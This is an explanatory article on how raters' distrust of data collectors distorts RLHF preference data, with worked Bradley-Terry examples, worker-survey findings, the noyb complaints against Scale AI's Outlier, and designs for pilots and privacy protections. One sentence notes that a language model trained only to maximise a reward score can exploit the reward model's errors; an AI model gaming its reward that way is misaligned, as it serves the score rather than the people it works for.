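# Collecting honest human ratings of AI outputs from raters who distrust the collector

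## What is collected, and how distrust distorts it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of the models' answers. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these judgements and adjust the model towards the kind of answer that people marked as better. They also use such judgements to compare finished models.

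A rater is anyone who judges outputs in this way, whether a paid contractor, a survey participant or an ordinary user of a chatbot. The collector is the company, contractor or researcher that gathers the ratings and decides how to use them. RLHF works well only if raters report what they think, and a rater who distrusts the collector may have good reasons not to.

### From ratings to a trained model

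*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which outputs people prefer. Finally, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers ask people to judge answers rather than write them because judging is far easier.

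Raters usually compare two outputs to the same prompt and choose the better one. On a common five-point form, the options are "A much better", "A slightly better", a tie, and the same two grades for B. Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which doesn't allow ties. Most collectors then discard the strength of the preference and train only on which output the rater preferred. Collectors can also ask for a score from 1 to 5 on a single output, then turn scores into comparisons by pairing the top-scored output for a prompt with a lower-scored one.

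Professional raters produce the comparisons for the most popular models, and developers usually hire them through data vendors. Lambert describes a small contract of this kind, worth about $500,000, in which the vendor delivered a batch of data each week for six weeks. A rater may therefore answer to a vendor and never deal with the developer that decides how the data is used. Chat products also collect ratings from their users, through thumbs up and down buttons or by showing two answers side by side. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that collectors can monitor hired raters closely, whereas a casual user might pick between two answers at random. AI models now generate much preference data too, though Lambert says the leading laboratories still treat human preferences as a competitive asset.

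To get from comparisons to a reward model, developers mostly rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests. Each answer has a score, s, and the scores fix the probability that a rater prefers A to B:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(s_A) / (exp(s_A) + exp(s_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

A's chance of winning is the exponential of A's score divided by the sum of the exponentials of both scores. Equal scores give 50%, and the chance approaches 100% as A's score rises further above B's. The chance depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both changes nothing. Comparisons therefore cannot show whether raters thought both answers were good or both were terrible.

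Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer) over all comparisons. If 70% of raters choose A over B, the best-fitting gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3, or about 0.85. This standard version gives every recorded choice the same weight, regardless of why the rater made it.

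*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the last step as training the language model to maximise its expected score minus a penalty for straying from its earlier behaviour. The penalty matters because the reward model is imperfect, and a language model trained only to maximise its score can end up exploiting the reward model's errors. The penalty does not protect against ratings that are wrong in the first place.

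### Three decisions and what drives them

Suppose a collector asks 1,000 contract raters to compare two answers to a question about software that tracks employees at work. Answer A criticises workplace monitoring, and answer B defends it. Of the raters, 700 truly prefer A and 300 prefer B. Raters who vote for A are also expressing a view of employers to a company that can affect their income.

Raters who distrust the collector may withhold answers, answer carelessly, or falsify their answers. Withholding means declining to take part or skipping particular questions. Careless answers carry little or no information about the rater's view. Falsification means deliberately reporting a judgement the rater does not hold.

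Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model the rater as someone who weighs payment against effort and turns the job down if it is worth less than not working. Their raters choose a care level, written η (eta): the share of items they judge properly, answering the rest by coin flip. The model has no term for harm that a truthful answer might bring on the rater. Distrust makes that term necessary:

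gain from an honest answer = payment − effort − cost of honest reporting

The more a rater expects to lose by giving the true answer, the stronger their reason to give a false one. A collector's good intentions don't weaken that reason unless raters believe in them.

In an invented example, an item pays 50 cents and judging it properly takes 20 cents' worth of effort. A rater who prefers answer A expects a recorded vote for A to do 40 cents' worth of harm. If skipping has a value of zero, answering honestly leaves this rater 10 cents worse off than skipping. Clicking at random takes no effort and lands on A half the time, for an average gain of 30 cents. The rater can gain 45 cents by spending 5 cents' worth of effort to see which answer defends monitoring, then voting for B.

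Without the expected harm, honesty would earn 30 cents and random clicking would earn 50, so collectors have to reward care even among raters who trust them. But even if checks force everyone to read properly, a distrustful rater still gains 40 cents, the full expected harm, by voting falsely for B instead of honestly for A. This arithmetic leaves out many people's dislike of lying, which will keep some of them honest even at a loss.

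### Where the cost comes from

The most familiar risk is that someone could link an answer to the rater's name and pass it to an employer, a client or a government. Because this risk comes from the recorded answer, the rater can avoid it by skipping the question or giving the safe answer.

Raters may also fear for their work or pay. A collector that compares answers with an official view can reject the work of raters who differ, or stop inviting them. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) reports that OpenAI once selected its raters by four criteria, one of which was agreement with its own researchers. A contractor could lose a job that way over a sincere disagreement, though this isn't evidence that anyone lied to get hired. Unlike the fear of exposure, this fear can apply even to a rater who is known only by an account number and whose opinions will never leave the company, because the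 rater can still lose the account.

A third problem arises when raters object to how the data will be used. A rater may not want to help build a product that will replace colleagues, or one meant for a purpose the rater thinks is wrong. Anonymity doesn't resolve this objection, because every careful answer makes the product a little better no matter who gave it. Such a rater might refuse the work, or accept the pay and answer carelessly.

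Finally, a rater may dislike the model that the ratings will produce. For example, a rater might think answer A is better but want chatbots to side with employers, as B does. Reporting A would give up some of the rater's influence over the model, and skipping the comparison would give up all of it, so the rater is tempted to report B. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a general weakness of the method, since raters can misreport to pull the final model towards their own beliefs and goals.

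Experimental evidence suggests that people act differently when they know they are training an AI, though it comes from a bargaining game and not from rating text. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects. A rejection leaves both with nothing. The researchers told some participants that their choices would train an AI to make proposals. Across five experiments, these participants changed their behaviour to teach the AI to offer fair splits, whether or not they could benefit themselves. The change persisted when they returned for a second session and learned that their choices would no longer train anything. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) had already found that people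 would give up money to change what an AI learned, even if they would never encounter it.

It is unclear how deliberate this is. In Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, participants rejected unfair offers even though accepting them would have maximised both their present and their future rewards. The researchers read this as a sign of intuition more than calculation. The 2024 experiments cannot settle the question because nobody asked the participants about their motives, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, from the researchers' university, WashU. The stakes were also low, with payouts of $1 to $6, and WashU reports roughly 200 to 300 people in each experiment. The participants had no particular reason to distrust the researchers. The results therefore support the general point that the expected use of an answer can change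 the answer, but they do not show how many raters would falsify a comparison. They also give reason not to assume that raters carefully calculate their own gain.

### What each distortion does to the result

With everyone honest and careful, A gets 700 votes out of 1,000.

Now suppose 30% of the raters in each camp answer at random. The 700 careful raters split 490 to 210 and the 300 careless ones split 150 to 150, so A gets 64%. In the model of Liu, Wang and colleagues, the care level η is 0.7 here, and A's share is η × 70% + (1 − η) × 50%.

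Suppose 700 of 1,000 raters prefer A and 300 prefer B. If raters are careful but half of those who prefer A skip the question, A gets 350 votes to B's 300, or 53.8% of the answers given. If nobody skips but 40% of those who prefer A report B, 280 votes move to B, and A loses with 420 votes, or 42%.

| What raters do | Votes for A | Votes for B | A's share | Fitted score gap, A minus B | Chance of A after training |
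|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answer honestly and with care | 700 | 300 | 70% | 0.85 | 97% |
| 30% answer at random | 640 | 360 | 64% | 0.58 | 91% |
| Half of those who prefer A skip | 350 | 300 | 53.8% | 0.15 | 65% |
| 40% of those who prefer A report B | 420 | 580 | 42% | −0.32 | 22% |

The last column shows how the ratings affect the trained model in a simplified case where the model can give only these two answers and starts out equally likely to give either. The best trade-off between score and penalty multiplies the odds of A by exp(gap/τ), where τ is the weight of the penalty. The table sets τ at 0.25 for illustration. At that weight, training exaggerates whatever majority the raters report. When 280 people falsify their ratings, the model goes from almost always giving A to giving it about one time in five.

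Truly random answers pull the result towards 50% but cannot push it past. Raters who always click the left-hand answer would favour whichever of A or B appeared there more often. Withholding reverses the result if more than 57% of A's supporters skip. Falsification reverses it if more than 29% of them vote for B, because each false vote takes one from A and adds one to B.

The bias also depends on who withholds. If half of each camp had skipped, the count would have been 350 to 150 and A would have kept its 70%. The result is biased when answering honestly is riskier for one side than for the other, which is likely on questions where the collector has a visible interest in the answer.

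### Why more of the same data does not help

Collecting more answers reduces random error but does not correct the distortion caused by distrust. With 1,000 answers and a 42% share for A, the 95% margin of error is about three percentage points either way. With 100,000 answers from raters who behave the same way, it shrinks to about 0.3 points. The collector is then almost certain that A's share is 42%, but is still just as wrong about what raters prefer. Similarly, the careless group's share settles at 64% and the withholding group's at 53.8%. More data from the careless group does confirm which answer is ahead, but the score gap stays too small.

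The collector can't correct the votes using the votes alone. A would get 42% of the votes if 42% of raters preferred it and everyone answered honestly. It would also get 42% if 60% preferred it and 30% of those reported B, or, as in the example, if 70% preferred it and 40% of those reported B. A larger sample would only measure the 42% more precisely. To tell these cases apart, the collector needs other evidence, such as how answers shift when the collector changes how much an honest answer could harm the rater.

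### Disagreement and unsettled views

None of this is a reason to doubt the 300 votes for B, which came from raters who prefer B. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too verbose. Many comparisons have no correct answer, and the 70–30 split is what the collector wanted to learn about the population. A collector that treats minority answers as lies and drops the raters who gave them removes good data and teaches the remaining raters that they will lose work if they disagree.

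Other raters have no settled view to report. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated comparisons after three days with their earlier choices hidden, and they favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The test was small and doesn't show why people switched. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people who hold no preference, people who form one on the spot, and faults in the measuring instrument. All three can produce unstable answers without any intent to deceive.

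The wording of the question can also change people's answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare routes taken by a simulated vehicle. In some settings, changing only the question, and not the rewards for each route, changed which routes they preferred.

Raters falsify a rating when they report a view different from the one they hold. Inconsistency is therefore poor evidence of falsification. A rater who picks A on Monday and B on Thursday may be sincere both times, while one who has decided that B is the safe answer will give B every time.

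## Finding out what raters fear

In the invented example about workplace monitoring, each rater who preferred answer A expected 40 cents' worth of harm from saying so. A real collector doesn't have this figure, so it has to find out what its raters think will happen to them, how many think so, and whether the worry changes what they report. Most of the field evidence is about what worries raters, and much less of it is about what worried raters then do.

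### Unclear standards and lost work

Between April and July 2025, the Alphabet Workers Union (part of the Communications Workers of America) and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States for their report, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and shared it through worker networks. The respondents named 28 employers, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. Some rated chatbot answers, while others rated search results, wrote content or checked it for safety.

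The survey's sample isn't random, so its percentages describe these 160 people, not raters in general. People with a grievance are more likely to fill in such a form and to send it to a friend, and a union has an interest in the results. The survey is still useful for learning which fears exist and where they come from.

Many of the raters' fears concern evaluation. When the researchers asked whether employers clearly stated what workers had to do to stay in good standing, only 14% called the standards completely clear, while half called them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. A former Outlier worker said that managers treated subjective projects as objective, and described a reviewer without the relevant expertise marking down an expert's work. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas reported almost no training and a required accuracy of 97%, judged against documents that covered only some of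 the answers raters had to assess. On a comparison with no correct answer, a rater can reach 97% only by guessing what the reviewers prefer. This gives raters a direct incentive to falsify their ratings, even if they don't suspect the company of anything sinister.

Raters also fear losing their accounts. In the survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those went unpaid during the suspension. The 31% figure needs some caution because the sentence reporting it also describes it as "nearly a quarter". One former Outlier worker was suspended for three months for violating "community guidelines", got what looked like a template email from support, and returned only because a friendly manager stepped in. The worker concluded that an automated flag had caused the suspension.

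Better-paid raters have some of the same worries. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes specialists who earn $150 an hour or more but are still easy to discard. In Hendrix's *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (2026), Posada, who studied Venezuelan data workers, argues that gig-style terms are spreading even to doctors and lawyers. A collector shouldn't assume that better-paid raters trust it.

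### Unknown clients and unwelcome uses

Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* reports that platforms often don't tell workers whom they are labelling data for or how it will be used, so raters have to guess. One worker interviewed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity had labelled satellite images and wondered what they were used for. An Outlier worker assumed that the work would end up serving warfare and "the police state". Some of these guesses have a basis. In May 2026 Scale AI, which runs Outlier, announced that the US Department of War's AI office had raised the ceiling on its agreement with the company from $100 million to $500 million (Rijo, 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*). Raters still can't tell from this what a particular comparison is for.

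Other raters know the purpose and dislike it. In the union survey, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. A contractor for the data vendor Mercor described training a model to make hiring decisions in place of recruiters. Eastern Eye's *Meta-linked Scale AI faces scrutiny over data scraping by gig workers* reports objections from contractors whose tasks included collecting material from social media.

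Raters may also doubt that they could enforce a company's privacy promise, which makes the promise less reassuring. Workers have sued Mercor over the collection and exposure of their personal data (Bindley, 2026, *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*). But one crowdwork platform used by Google made workers give up their right to collective legal action, according to a 2024 Intercept Brasil investigation cited by the research organisation SOMO.

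### The Outlier complaints

On 27 October 2026, the Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Each complaint is on behalf of one worker. Two went to the Austrian regulator and one each to the French, Italian and Dutch regulators. Scale AI's Outlier platform has more than 900,000 freelance workers, whose tasks include writing prompts and ranking AI answers, according to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026). That figure is the size of the platform, not the number of workers noyb found under surveillance.

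The first of the complaints' three allegations is that advertising and analytics trackers run while people work. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) gives details from two of the filings. One Dutch worker's network traffic on 22 May 2026 showed connections to trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google and several analytics firms. The French complaint alleges that one of those firms' tools, Fullstory, logged cursor movements and keyboard input. Reuters reported that the filings mention as many as 19 trackers, and that researchers could replay a whole work session from some of the activity records.

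noyb's second allegation is that workers have to submit to repeated biometric identity checks by a firm called Persona, using identity documents and video of their faces. Finally, noyb says that Scale never answered workers who asked for copies of their own data.

On 28 October Scale told Reuters that the complaints were "unfounded and inaccurate". It said that it discloses its practices, that contributors agree to them, and that it doesn't sell contributors' personal data or use it to train customers' models. It said the monitoring is for checking identity, preventing fraud, protecting clients' confidential projects and paying people accurately. As of 3 November no regulator had established wrongdoing, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026).

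The undisputed facts may matter more than the disputed ones to a collector trying to understand distrust. Popular AI reviewed Outlier's published terms. Scale's March 2026 privacy policy allows it to share personal information with social media and advertising networks for marketing, and to keep identity-check data for up to two years after a worker's last contact. On projects with screen monitoring, a separate August 2026 notice allows Scale to take an image of the worker's screen about once a minute, and sometimes video. The images can include other tabs and private notifications. Scale normally deletes still images after seven days and video after 90, with exceptions for investigations. An automated detection can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single image.

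Contributors can refuse screen monitoring, but they then can't do paid sessions on projects that require it. Scale emphasised agreement in its public reply, but its own notice gives the company's "legitimate interests", rather than consent, as the legal basis for the monitoring.

A rater who has read these terms has reason to think that a rating on a monitored project is not anonymous, because the image of the screen may show the answer and the account identifies the rater. This is true even if Scale wins every complaint and never looks at anyone's opinions. Sharing workers' data is also not unusual. Northeastern University tested nine workplace-monitoring platforms, none specific to AI rating, and found that all nine passed identifying details such as names and email addresses to third parties.

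AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that Google Help contractors employed by Accenture won a contract in 2024 that prohibits keystroke and mouse monitoring software. Workers can press only so many demands in a negotiation, so this is better evidence that they mind being watched than a survey answer would be.

### What a feedback button sends

Ordinary chatbot users, who don't depend on the developer for pay, mainly risk exposing the conversation itself, which may be about an illness or a dispute at work. To learn much from a thumbs down, a developer has to keep both the prompt and the answer.

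In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both told users that rating an answer could send the company the whole conversation. OpenAI said it might train on that conversation even if the user had opted out of training. Anthropic said it kept feedback for up to five years. Developers revise such terms often, so a collector should check the wording its own users currently see.

These terms give a user with a private conversation a good reason not to click the rating buttons. They will deter users only if users read them and care, which a developer can test. It could give a random half of its users a button that sends only the rating, with a short notice saying so, and show the other half an equally short notice that the conversation is sent too. If more people click the rating-only button, and the increase is mostly in conversations about health or work, privacy is the likely reason. An equal increase on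 every topic might just mean that people found one notice less annoying.

Such a test needs a lot of traffic because few people rate anything. If users rate 1% of conversations, detecting a rise to 1.2% takes about 43,000 conversations in each half, assuming a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real rise.

### From distrust to changed answers

The evidence so far shows that some raters are distrustful, or have grounds to be, but none of it compares the ratings people give when they trust the collector with those they give when they don't. The union survey has one finding about behaviour. More than 60% of workers with time targets at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on, but they said they did this because the target was too short, not because they were afraid.

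Survey researchers in other fields have studied the connection between fear and misreporting for decades. In *Sensitive Questions in Surveys*, Tourangeau and Yan (2007) reviewed studies of topics such as illegal drug use, abortion and sexual behaviour, and concluded that misreporting is common and depends largely on the situation. People edit their answers to avoid embarrassment in front of an interviewer or trouble from third parties.

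People's answers also depend on who they think is asking. *The autocratic bias* (Tannenberg, 2022) used opinion polls from more than thirty African countries to compare respondents who thought the government had commissioned the poll with those who thought an independent body had. In the more autocratic countries, those who thought it was the government gave more favourable answers about trust, approval and corruption. The pattern did not hold for harmless questions, or in the more democratic countries. The study did not assign these beliefs at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

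Neither work concerns ratings of AI outputs, and preferring one chatbot answer to another is usually much less dangerous than criticising an autocratic government, so the effect can't be assumed to be the same size among raters. The bargaining experiments by Treiman and colleagues did concern AI training, but not distrust of the people running it. A collector that wants to know whether fear is distorting its ratings will have to test its own raters.

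### Interviews by an outside party

Interviews should come first, because the collector needs to learn which questions raters consider risky and which answers they consider safe. A university group or a worker organisation is a better interviewer than the vendor or the developer, because raters have the same reasons to be guarded with those two as they do when rating. The interviewer should pick raters at random from the full list of accounts, including suspended workers and people who have left, and give the collector a summary of themes with no names or recordings.

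The collector also has to release interviewees in writing from their nondisclosure agreements, at least for the interview. AWU-CWA and TechEquity kept most of their sources anonymous to protect them from retaliation. An interviewer's promise of confidentiality won't help much if the rater's contract forbids the conversation.

Concrete questions work best, such as who the rater thinks ordered the work, who can see which answer the rater chose, and what happened the last time a reviewer disagreed with the rater. The interviewer can also show the rater a comparison and ask which answer a cautious colleague would pick. That lets people describe a danger without admitting that they have ever lied.

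Outsiders conducted interviews as part of the research behind the Outlier complaints. Le Bonniec and Casilli, in *AI Workers' rights litigation*, describe 30 planned interviews with AI trainers in 12 EU countries and more than 50 internal training documents. But the project's stated purpose was to support lawsuits, so trainers with grievances had more reason to take part than contented ones. Interviews that a collector commissions may have the opposite bias if the angriest raters refuse to talk to anyone the company has paid.

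Interviews can reveal that a fear exists, but you can't tell from a few interviews how common it is. If one rater in ten holds a particular fear, there is a 21% chance that none of 15 randomly chosen interviewees holds it (0.9^15). With 30 interviewees, the chance falls to 4%. Even a fear that comes up in every interview may have no effect on the ratings, because people can resent having their screens recorded and still vote honestly.

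### A pilot that varies who collects the data

To find out whether distrust changes answers, the collector can randomly assign raters to two groups that do the same work for different organizations. In the workplace-monitoring comparison, where A is the critical answer, one group rates for the company and the other for a university that keeps the individual answers and gives the company only totals. Pay, wording, time limits and item order are the same for both groups.

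The arrangement must be real. A company that puts a university's name on its own form is deceiving its raters, and will confirm their distrust if they find out.

Each group should also rate some comparisons that nobody could find risky, such as a clear and a muddled explanation of tides, to help separate fear from carelessness. Suppose that in the university group 70% prefer A on monitoring and 80% prefer the clear explanation of tides. If 30% of the company group answer at random and the rest answer like the university group, both results move towards 50%, falling to 64% and 71%. Falsification should change the monitoring result but not the tides result, and it can push A below 50%, which random answering can't do.

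Before the pilot starts, the collector should write down which answers it expects to differ between the groups, and in which direction, based on the interviews. With enough comparisons, some answers will differ by chance, and it is easy to invent a fear afterwards to explain each difference.

The table takes the university group's results as 70% for A and 80% for the clear explanation, with almost no refusals.

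| Result in the company group | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| 42% for A on monitoring; still 80% on tides | Raters falsify in the company's favour | Raters in the university group chose A to please academics; A's supporters turned down the company's invitation |
| 35% refuse the monitoring question; hardly anyone refuses tides | Raters withhold a view they think is risky | Raters feel more obliged to give a university a complete set of answers |
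| 64% on monitoring and 71% on tides | Raters answer carelessly for the company | Raters find university research more interesting, with no distrust involved |
| No difference on either | Who collects the data doesn't affect the answers | Raters distrust both collectors, didn't notice the name, or think the company sees everything anyway |

Researchers should be careful when interpreting a result of "no difference" on platforms that monitor their workers. If the platform captures the screen in both groups, it is still watching the raters who see a university's name at the top of the page. In that case, the university should run its part on its own website, without the platform's trackers. It would also help to have a third group do the company's version on the university's website, to show whether the change of website alone affects answers.

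The collector can check whether raters believed the message by asking them, after their last comparison, who they think can see their individual answers. If most people in both groups answer "the company", the pilot was a weak test of the message. The collector should still compare everyone in one group with everyone in the other, including those who didn't believe it. Comparing believers with doubters would repeat the weakness in the African poll data, since people who believe a promise may differ from those who don't in many other ways.

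If each invitation names its collector, the pilot shows whether the company's name keeps people away, but the two groups may contain different kinds of people. Another option is to recruit everyone with the same accurate but general invitation, name the collector before the first comparison, and let anyone leave with pay. The collector then knows who left after learning the name.

The number of raters needed depends on the smallest difference worth finding. With the same false-alarm rate and chance of detection as before, the number in each group is

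n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares for A. Telling 70% from 60% takes about 350 raters in each group, and telling 70% from 65% takes about 1,370. Small distortions are expensive to find, so it makes sense to spend the pilot on the few questions that came up most in the interviews.

A clear difference still doesn't reveal the true split. If A gets 66% under the university's name and 42% under the company's, changing the collector moved the result by 24 points. The true figure could be 70%, if a few raters were nervous even about the university, or 60%, if some told the academics what they thought academics wanted to hear. If the interviews point to fear of the company and nobody mentions wanting to please the university, 70% is more plausible, but the votes can't confirm it.

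### Refusals, question by question

Refusals are the easiest evidence to gather, because a collector can count them during ordinary work without running an experiment. The form should offer separate buttons for "I would rather not say", "I can't judge this" and "both are equally good", because a single skip button can't be used to tell frightened raters from confused ones.

If many raters refuse a question, they may be afraid to answer it, or the question may just be long, difficult or unpleasant. In the union survey, time limits alone caused a lot of skipping. The collector should compare refusals of a sensitive question with refusals of others of similar length and difficulty or, better, compare refusals of the same question between the two pilot groups. If 12% refuse it under the company's name and 3% under the university's, difficulty can't explain the difference, because both groups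 saw identical text.

The refusal rate also doesn't show which side is refusing. In the monitoring example, a 35% rate could mean that half of A's supporters refused, which distorts the result, or that 35% of each side did, leaving the result undistorted. Correcting for refusals requires assumptions or extra data about who refused.

A low refusal count doesn't prove trust either, especially where raters could lose work by refusing. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that raters could skip specialised answers they lacked the expertise to judge until a policy change at Google in late 2024 encouraged them to rate whatever parts they understood. A worker at Telus feared that opting out of sensitive content would mean having no tasks. Raters with this kind of fear may give the safe answer instead, which keeps the refusal count low where falsification is most likely. A collector can test for this by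 selecting a random half of the sensitive comparisons and paying the same for "I would rather not say" as for an answer. If that half has more refusals and fewer votes for the safe answer than the other half, some of the safe votes in the other half probably came from raters who wanted to refuse, although a few people will also choose the paid refusal because it is quicker.

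## Lowering what an honest answer can cost

The rater in the workplace-monitoring example expected 40 cents' worth of harm from an honest vote for answer A. That could reflect a 10% chance that the employer learns of the vote and $4 of harm if it does. A collector can reduce either the chance or the harm. If it cuts the chance to 2%, the expected harm falls to 8 cents, and so does the rater's gain from voting falsely for B.

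But these are the rater's own estimates. A company could delete every name on its servers without changing any answers, because raters wouldn't know. An outsider therefore needs to be able to check each protection. The table lists the main protections in the order a collector would adopt them.

| Measure | Fear it answers | What the rater still takes on trust | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
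| Collect less about the rater | Someone links an answer to a name | The site records nothing beyond what it lists | Record the site's network traffic during a task |
| Keep identity and payment records apart from answers | A manager looks up who voted for what | Nobody joins the two sets of records | Ask ordinary staff to find a test rater's answers |
| Use an independent custodian | The company sees individual answers | The custodian is honest and can resist pressure | Read the contract and inspect what the custodian sends the company |
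| State and limit the uses | Ratings serve a product the rater objects to | Nobody copies the ratings into another project | Compare training-data records with the uses raters accepted |
| Set deletion dates | A leak, sale or change of policy years later | No copies survive | Search live systems and backups for test accounts after the date |
| Guarantee base pay | An unwelcome opinion costs the rater money | Future work doesn't depend on answers either | Compare payments with completed work |
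| Provide appeals and ban retaliation | The rater loses the account, or the work dries up | Managers don't find another pretext | Review closed appeals and compare later invitations |

### Collecting less

A collector studying whether preferences differ between countries needs each rater's country, but not a date of birth or a video of the rater's face. TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, the questionnaire behind their report on data workers, did not require identifying information.

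Collecting more data about raters can also change who takes part. *Privacy Attitudes toward Mouse Tracking* warns that some groups may be more likely than others to drop out of a survey that asks to record their mouse movements, which could skew the results. A collector that tracks cursors to catch careless raters could lose the raters who are most wary of it.

Collecting no identifying details creates other problems. *A study in University of Ruhuna for investigating prevalence, risk factors*, a survey about students' mental health, didn't ask for a name, student number or faculty. The researchers therefore couldn't reward participants, and students couldn't withdraw their answers after submitting them. Professional raters need to be paid, so they need some kind of account.

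### Pseudonymous accounts and custodians

A pseudonymous account identifies a rater by a code that stays the same throughout a project. A custodian, an organisation independent of the collector, keeps the list connecting codes to people, so neither needs to have both a rater's name and their answers. The rater gives the custodian a name and payment details, receives a code, such as 4471, and logs in with it. The collector can check how carefully that rater works by showing them the same comparison twice or mixing in items with a known answer. At the end of the week, the collector tells the custodian that code 4471 rated 120 items, and the custodian pays the rater.

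The codes should be random. If the collector makes them by scrambling email addresses with a standard formula, anyone who has the addresses can run the same formula and match the results. Giving each rater a new code for each project also stops the collector from building a profile of one person's opinions over several years. Payments can identify raters too. If the collector pays $41.37 to a named person, and only one code earned $41.37 that week, the collector can match that code to the person. The collector can avoid this by paying the custodian one lump sum to distribute.

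In a stricter version, the custodian also receives the answers. It checks whether the raters were careful, removes the codes, shuffles the comparisons and passes them to the collector. The collector can still train a reward model, because the standard method needs only the prompt, the two outputs and the rater's choice. But the collector can no longer investigate a rater whose answers look suspicious.

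A May 2026 survey of telecoms workers about AI used a similar arrangement. According to RA Union (2026), the Communications Workers of America placed the survey on a Cornell University page and promised that individual answers would not go to employers or to the union itself.

Collectors who will not pay for a custodian can at least store names and answers separately. *Evaluating Patient Perspectives of Provider Professionalism on Twitter* did this by keeping contact details for a prize draw apart from patients' answers. Separate storage stops a curious manager from seeing who gave which answer, but a company that holds both files can still join them.

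A custodian can also come under legal pressure. In the United States, a Certificate of Confidentiality is meant to let researchers refuse demands for data that identifies participants. *Institutional Review Boards' Use and Understanding of Certificates of Confidentiality* surveyed 246 chairs of research ethics boards. About 45% agreed that the certificates give nearly absolute protection against forced disclosure, and 31% disagreed. An ordinary commercial rating contract would probably not qualify for a certificate. Destroying the list of names early is a better defence, because nobody can then hand it over.

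### How someone can recognise a rater without a name

Suppose a file covers 1,000 raters and lists language, occupation and age group next to each rater's code. If 5% speak Dutch, a tenth of those are nurses, and a fifth of those nurses are over 60, the file contains one Dutch-speaking nurse over 60. Anyone who knows that this person rates for the company can find all of their answers.

Totals can also reveal individual votes. If all five raters in a group chose A, the total shows how each of them voted. If a daily report shows 21 votes for A out of 30 on Monday and 22 out of 31 on Tuesday, and one rater joined in between, that rater chose A. The collector can reduce these risks by publishing totals only for groups of, say, 20 or more, and only when a batch is complete.

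Murdoch, Simon and colleagues (2014) surveyed American veterans for *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate*. They wanted to compare people who replied with people who didn't, even when the replies were anonymous, so each questionnaire carried a code for broad facts such as age group, branch of service and benefit status. Their example code could apply to hundreds of thousands of veterans, but they had written to only 324, so a rare combination could have pointed to very few people in their sample. To protect veterans, their system deleted each person's name and code from its files when the reply arrived. They also disguised the code as part of the return address. A collector with distrustful raters should not copy this, because a rater who discovered the disguise would have good reason to doubt everything else in the letter.

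Written explanations are harder to protect because a rater's favourite phrases or spelling mistakes may match emails they sent to the support desk. A custodian can replace each explanation with a category, such as "too long" or "factually wrong", but this loses detail. Even bare choices can identify someone. Twenty comparisons with two options each allow 1,048,576 patterns of answers, so a person who rated the same twenty items under their own name elsewhere may be easy to match. Removing names doesn't prevent such matches, but randomizing the answers can help.

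### Uses and deletion dates

A useful statement of purpose names the product the ratings will train, the kind of client, and the people who can see individual answers. It also rules out the uses raters fear, such as assessing staff. "To improve our services" is so broad that raters can't tell how their answers will be used. If the collector doesn't yet know every use, it can promise to ask raters again before adding one.

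Raters can't see which data trained a model, so they have little chance of catching a breach of the contract. An auditor needs access to the company's training records, and the contract should set a penalty that the company pays to the raters if it commits a breach.

The collector should set an early date for deleting the list of names and a later one for deleting the answers. The list has to last until raters have been paid and had time to appeal, perhaps 30 days after the project ends. Once it is deleted, nobody can find and withdraw one person's answers. *Gender-Based and Sexualized Behaviors in Perioperative Workplaces in Türkiye* (2026) reports a study that accepted this limit from the start. The researchers told participants that they could stop only before submitting, and stored the answers for five years with no link to participants.

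An auditor can create some test accounts before the project starts and search for them after the deletion date, including in backups. Before they agree, raters should know that deleting a rating doesn't remove its influence from a reward model that has already trained on it.

### Pay, appeals and retaliation

With guaranteed base pay, a rater earns the same for choosing A, choosing B or clicking "I would rather not say". The collector can still stop giving work to people who answer carelessly, but it needs evidence of carelessness other than an unusual opinion.

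The guarantee also has to cover suspensions. Most suspended workers in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey went unpaid while they waited. A fair appeals process would give the rater a written reason, a decision by someone who had no part in the suspension, and a deadline. Base pay would continue until then. Raters with pseudonymous accounts can appeal through the custodian, so that complaining doesn't reveal their names.

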